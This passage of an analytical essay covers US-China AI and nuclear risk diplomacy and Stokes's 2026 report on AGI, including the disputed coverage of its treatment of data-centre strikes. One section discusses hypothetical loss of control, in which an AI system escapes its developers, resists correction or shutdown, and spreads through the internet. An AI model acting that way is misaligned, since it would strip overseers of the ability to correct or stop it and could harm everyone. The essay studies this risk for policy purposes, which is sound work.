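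Biden and Xi took up the narrower question in November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). Stokes had proposed a similar principle to Congress's China commission nine months earlier. In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), he and Daniel Remler, a CNAS colleague who works on technology, described the result as an agreement that humans would "always make the final decision", which is a little firmer than the leaders' wording.

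The statement commits both governments politically. If either gave a machine the power to launch nuclear weapons, it would publicly contradict its own leader. But the statement is not a treaty, and it includes no right to inspect the other country's systems and no penalty for violations. A later president or general secretary could drop it. Perry World House notes that governments have found it easy to disavow the idea of an algorithm launching nuclear weapons but have made no formal commitment to renounce it.

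The statement is also narrow. It leaves both countries free to use AI to detect attacks, choose targets and recommend a response, and to send autonomous software into each other's command networks. Russia is not a party to it. The statement doesn't define human control, so an officer who approves a machine's recommendation after thirty seconds could arguably satisfy it.

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published by AI Frontiers, points out that authoritarian leaders dislike handing important decisions to other people or machines, and that in China only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order a nuclear launch. Both countries will therefore probably keep Biden and Xi's promise to leave humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it may change little of what they do.

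Stokes and Remler proposed that Trump reaffirm the 2024 commitment, have experts from both countries work out what it means in practice, and extend the talks to conventional weapons. They conceded that China had a poor record of keeping agreements, citing a 2015 cybersecurity deal, and that talks could at best stop AI from setting off a crisis and help leaders halt an escalation. In September 2026 the Chinese account of Xi's meeting with Trump said that AI "must be kept under human control", which is broader than the 2024 wording and even less specific.

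### The recommendations and conditions in 2026

The 2025 report makes eight recommendations, including the one on human control. Three others are steps the American government can take on its own: building expertise on AI and nuclear weapons and on how all three countries approach them, including AI in its oversight and reviews of the US arsenal, and investing in AI-enabled cyber and space capabilities that make its networks harder to attack.

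The authors also wanted Washington to consult closely with allies about how AI will affect extended deterrence, the American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The remaining proposals are diplomatic. The authors wanted Washington to raise AI in talks on nuclear and other strategic risks, raise those risks in talks on AI, promote norms for the safe use of AI around nuclear arsenals, and pursue a full set of risk-reduction and crisis-management measures with China and Russia.

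Conditions in 2026 make several of these proposals harder to carry out. According to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, Trump decided not to conduct a Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which every administration since 1994 had explained its policy on using nuclear weapons. That removes the obvious place for a review of AI and leaves the standing of the 2022 promise uncertain. New START has expired, so negotiators have no American-Russian arms treaty to which they could add rules on AI. In July 2026 China tested a missile in the Pacific for only the third time, so the exchange of test information that Stokes proposed in March 2025 would still be useful.

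The advice to bring nuclear risks into talks on AI has held up better. Perry World House now hopes that interest in AI safety can revive nuclear risk reduction. It argues that AI's rapid progress is less of an obstacle than it seems, because armed forces adopt new tools slowly. Stokes and Remler made a compatible argument in 2026, calling military AI the most tractable AI issue between Washington and Beijing because both want to avoid unintended escalation.

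The most specific recent proposals came from Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. They published their recommendations in September 2026 (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Reuters). Both had taken part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust".

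Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wanted to explicitly ban AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents, so one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

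These ideas would fill some of the gaps in the 2024 statement. A ban on autonomous attacks against command systems would directly address entanglement, and a shared definition of human control would make it harder for either side to claim that a hurried approval meets it. The proposals also fit the advice Stokes and his co-authors gave in 2025, though their report covered Russia as well. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by mid-September. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an official channel for AI incidents, without any means of enforcement or verification.

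The hotline is the least certain of the proposals. Leaders would have only minutes in a nuclear false alarm, but Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom Baptista and Chen quoted, said that Chinese officials avoid talking to the Americans until their top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

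## The 2026 report on AGI and the dispute over strikes on data centres

Stokes turned from military AI to AGI in *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on 27 August 2026. He asked how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China, a question he thought had received less rigorous attention than the technology itself. His definition of AGI, human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, is common but loose. People who accept it could still disagree about whether a system qualifies if it outperforms most lawyers and programmers but cannot mend a pipe.

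Stokes assumed a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, and did not forecast whether or when it will arrive. He used what he called "informed speculation", based on the history of US-China rivalry and international relations, to work out what might follow. Readers who think AGI is far off can therefore still accept his conclusions about what would happen if it arrived. But the assumption doesn't help a government decide how much to spend on preparing, because that depends on how likely AGI is and how soon it might come. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, an article for the technology site Futurism, wrote that Stokes began by assuming AGI was inevitable, which is a stronger claim than Stokes made.

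### Whether China is pursuing AGI

Stokes interpreted China's approach to AGI through four "lenses" and concluded that it was a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it was not the "North Star" for Chinese AI researchers and companies that it is in Silicon Valley, and he thought it might never be.

Most experts who have written on the question doubt that China is racing to build AGI, according to *PLA Daily Translation*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Chinese government's AI+ Action Plan of August 2025 set targets of 70 percent AI adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but contained little about the most advanced models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, found little evidence in 2025 of a top-down AGI effort. Kyle Chan of RAND, an American research organisation, reached similar conclusions in February 2026, noting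 that Chinese policy documents rarely mention AGI.

The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research group, disagrees. It describes a system in which the state builds computing centres, pays for research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are supposed to apply breakthroughs on a large scale. It also cites Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Wu runs a company that sells computing power, so his enthusiasm is weak evidence of what the Communist Party wants.

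Counting how often Chinese policy documents mention AGI is also unreliable, because the usual Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI". Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector, where a secret programme would most likely be. Stokes's mixed verdict is hard to disprove, but it is a fair summary of such poor evidence.

China might also reach AGI by another route. *China's Embodied AI*, a CSET study (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), found that China supports "embodied" AI, which is built into robots and drones, both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. American companies have mostly focused on large models. According to the South China Morning Post, Stokes named robotics and embodied AI as areas where China could make a surprise breakthrough. The research group Epoch AI, however, puts the United States months ahead in the most advanced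 models.

### How AGI could change the balance of power

Stokes argued that neither country would dominate the world simply by building AGI. The country that built it would also have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which would require AGI to do specific valuable tasks cost-effectively compared with the alternatives. He thought this conversion could sometimes fail altogether.

CNAS's summary lists five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries: economic growth, influence over information, military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and political effects. Stokes discussed limits on each because he thought the debate "often veers into the fantastical".

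Growth illustrates why limits matter. Suppose AGI makes the work behind 30 percent of an economy's costs ten times as productive and leaves the other 70 percent unchanged. If every product needs the same mix of the two kinds of work, the cost of producing it falls from 1 to 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73, so the economy can produce about 37 percent more. Even if AGI did its share of the work for nothing, output would rise by only 43 percent until AGI could also do some of the rest. A gain of that size would still be enormous for a country whose rival had none, but it is far from unlimited growth.

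A country could gain influence over the world's information if people elsewhere relied on its AI for news, search and advice. Other governments could block the system or choose a competitor, so that influence would depend partly on the alternatives available. New military capabilities would also depend on more than the model. An AGI might design a better missile in a week, but people would still have to build and test it and train crews to use it. Stokes had described in 2024 how badly the PLA might manage such changes.

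The political effects would come later, as AGI changed societies. Stokes worried that it could damage social cohesion at home and abroad. A government that became richer through AGI while millions of its citizens lost their jobs might have less support for an ambitious foreign policy.

### Misalignment and loss of control

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Loss of control means that people also can no longer correct the system or shut it down. Stokes limited the mechanism to large-scale misalignment, which excludes the ordinary errors that developers find and fix.

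Stokes treated loss of control over AI as something that could change the balance of power between the United States and China, as well as the danger to everybody that AI safety researchers usually discuss. If a runaway Chinese system wrecked only Chinese power grids and banks, the United States would gain relative power. If the system spread through the internet, both countries could lose so much that their relative positions hardly mattered. One government might also mistake the other's runaway system for a deliberate attack, the kind of misreading Stokes had worried about since 2023.

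Competition makes such a failure more likely because testing takes time. For example, six more months of tests might cut the chance of a disastrous failure from 10 percent to 4 percent but raise the chance that the rival finishes first by 20 percentage points. A government that thinks coming second is half as bad as the disaster would skip the tests, because the added risk of losing would be as bad as 10 points of disaster risk and the tests remove only 6. A government that thinks coming second is a fifth as bad would run them, because the added risk of losing would then be equivalent to 4 points.

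Stokes's argument that AGI does not automatically bring dominance therefore matters for safety. If he is right, coming second is less harmful than many people in Washington fear, and both countries can take more care.

Misalignment is one of his five mechanisms, but none of his nine recommendations is specifically about alignment research or how American companies should test their own systems. The closest are his proposals to track the capabilities of the most advanced systems and to put AGI on the agenda of talks with China. He also advised Washington to prepare to copy or steal Chinese AGI, which could make the misalignment problem worse, because a stolen model would have the same faults as the original and American engineers would know less than its makers about how it was trained.

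Chinese and American leaders would also plainly want the same outcome if a system escaped its makers' control, which is true of few other AGI problems. Beijing would have its own reasons to shut the system down, and American officials could help by sharing what they had seen. For this danger, a working channel between the two governments would be more useful than most of the competitive measures in the report.

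### Four phases and nine recommendations

Stokes divided the future into four phases. In the first, both countries are pursuing AGI. In the second, one is close to achieving it. In the third, only one has it, and in the fourth, both do. While the countries are competing on roughly equal terms, each government has to decide where to invest and what technology to withhold. If its rival gets close to AGI, a government has to decide whether to intervene.

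He warned that the phases might be hard to tell apart, because AGI may arrive gradually or out of sight. Intelligence agencies could then disagree for months about which phase the world was in, which would leave a plan to act when China is "on the cusp" without a clear trigger.

The report makes nine recommendations for American policymakers:

- balance investments in AI that will pay off soon against longer-term ones
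- make sure that American resources and technology do not help China develop AI
- set up diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China, and put the possible arrival of AGI on the agenda
- develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems
- rehearse, in a scenario exercise, when and how to step in against a Chinese AGI programme
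- get ready to reverse engineer Chinese AGI, or steal it, if Beijing has it before Washington does
- curb the spread of authoritarian digital infrastructure
- offer other countries AGI that is compatible with democracy, without needlessly constraining their choices
- create programmes to soften AGI's effects on society

Stokes accepted that rivalry and coordination would be in tension, as they had been in his 2023 recommendations. He wanted policymakers to manage that tension and thought both unmanaged competition and "unrealistic cooperation" were mistakes.

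Tracking AGI is the most useful of these proposals, because several others depend on it. Diplomats need to know what they are discussing, and nobody can sensibly plan to intervene against a programme whose progress they cannot measure. The scenario exercise closely resembles RAND's Day After AGI exercises, in which players act as the president's senior national security officials and recommend a response to an AI crisis, but players in Stokes's version would face a more dangerous question.

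### The dispute over military strikes

The summary on CNAS's website does not mention bombing or military strikes. In it, Stokes recommended that the government test "when and how the United States might intervene", without listing the means. The website carries only the summary and introduction. A commenter on a discussion forum searched it for "bombing" and concluded that the press had made up its quotations.

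Several outlets, however, attribute the discussion of strikes to the full report. The South China Morning Post reported on 4 September that Stokes had called on the government to consider whether diplomacy, espionage, cyber operations and physical attacks could stop China from achieving AGI first. The options included striking the data centres that train and run the system if China was close to AGI or had achieved it, as well as preventive strikes before China had AGI. Agencies would have to work out which facilities to attack and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war.

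Wilkins quoted the report in more detail. Stokes wrote that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltrating its facilities or launching cyberattacks, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Data centres could also "be bombed with conventional munitions", but this "would cross a major threshold" in US-China relations. An article on the French site Developpez.com, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, quoted him as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

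At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions, according to the South China Morning Post. He compared this to the way an earlier generation of policymakers had learned about nuclear weapons and then worked "backwards from the science to the policy implications". Wilkins combined part of this spoken remark with the passage on bombing, as though Stokes had written both.

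The headlines were even less careful. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), which used the South China Morning Post's headline, kept the word "consider". The headline of Collins's TechRadar article, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026), presented the option as an instruction and attributed it to a "Former Obama Admin Official". (Stokes had worked for Vice President Biden.) The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, attributed the proposal to CNAS as a whole, although CNAS takes no institutional positions.

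Stokes wanted agencies to study preventive strikes in enough detail to choose targets and weapons, but he did not call for the United States to bomb China now.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, told the South China Morning Post that strikes would "risk starting a shooting war between two nuclear armed powers". He called it "the height of recklessness" to attack data centres because of how China "might or might not" use them in future. Stokes had already largely conceded the risk of war. He does not appear to have publicly answered the objection about uncertainty, which is harder for him because he himself wrote that AGI's arrival might be impossible to observe. A preventive attack targets a threat that may develop later, so the attacker has to be confident about what the other side is building and how it will use it. Most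 international lawyers regard such attacks as illegal for much the same reason.

Chinese commentary made a similar objection. Guancha's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), whose title calls the idea utterly reckless, accused Stokes of using a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. The article acknowledged that a think tank's report is not US government policy, but said that discussing such strikes openly would poison the atmosphere.

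There is still a reasonable case for studying the question. If China seemed close to AGI, a president might have to choose among bad options within days, and officials who had already studied the consequences of bombing would be better able to argue against it. Data centres have also become military targets. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But Iran was already in conflict with the United States, while a preventive strike on China would probably start a conflict.

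The benefits of a strike are also doubtful. Suppose China's leading AGI project uses a quarter of the country's AI computing power, and an American attack destroys 60 percent of the total. If Beijing gives the project all that remains, and engineers can link the surviving machines well enough, the project will have 40 percent of the original total, more than it had before the attack. To reduce the project's computing power, the United States would have to destroy more than three-quarters of the total, and China could then start replacing its losses. A larger attack would delay AGI more, but it would also be more likely to lead to general war.

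The logic of prevention also applies to both countries. Because the United States is ahead in advanced models, China is currently more likely to be the one that considers sabotage to avoid falling behind. American officials who argue that a country may attack its rival's data centres for this reason would also be giving Beijing an argument for attacking American ones. "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", described in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, is a 2025 proposal to base deterrence on this symmetry. Under it, each power holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects the others to sabotage it. The powers keep this stable by communicating clearly the steps by which they would escalate, opening data centres to outside view and building them far from cities.

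In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, former Pentagon official Mark Beall called discussion of bombing data centres "irresponsible rhetoric", but warned that the idea was taking hold in capitals around the world. In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommended making the AI ecosystem more resilient so that the United States could deter conflict over AI and protect its own technological progress. They saw danger in the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

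Stokes has good reason to agree with them, given his own account of power. The case for the strikes he wanted the government to consider, which would risk a nuclear war, is strongest if a Chinese lead in AGI would be decisive and permanent. But in the first half of his report, he argued that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. If China still had to spend years turning AGI into growth and weapons, the United States would have time to catch up, copy the technology or negotiate.

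Stealing the technology would be less dangerous than bombing it. Stokes argued that China's alleged theft of American intellectual property would justify such theft "legally and normatively", though one country's theft does not ordinarily make another's lawful. A practical problem, he said, was that American intelligence had "not been organised for espionage to gather technological secrets for decades".

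### AI diplomacy and the September talks

The coverage of strikes drew attention away from Stokes's call for diplomacy, which came at an unusually good time. Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, which Stokes thought had improved the prospects for AI diplomacy. The two leaders planned to meet again in late September, about two weeks after Hendrix moderated a discussion in Washington on 11 September (Hendrix 2026, *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*).

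At the event on 3 September, Stokes said the "best case scenario" was that both sides would find the talks "constructive".

The leaders did somewhat better than that by agreeing to the official channel for AI incidents. Even without enforcement or verification, it could help if one government's system caused damage and the other suspected an attack. Stokes had also wanted the governments to discuss AGI before it arrived. An incident channel is poorly suited to that, because a country could come very close to AGI without any event that its rival would call an incident.
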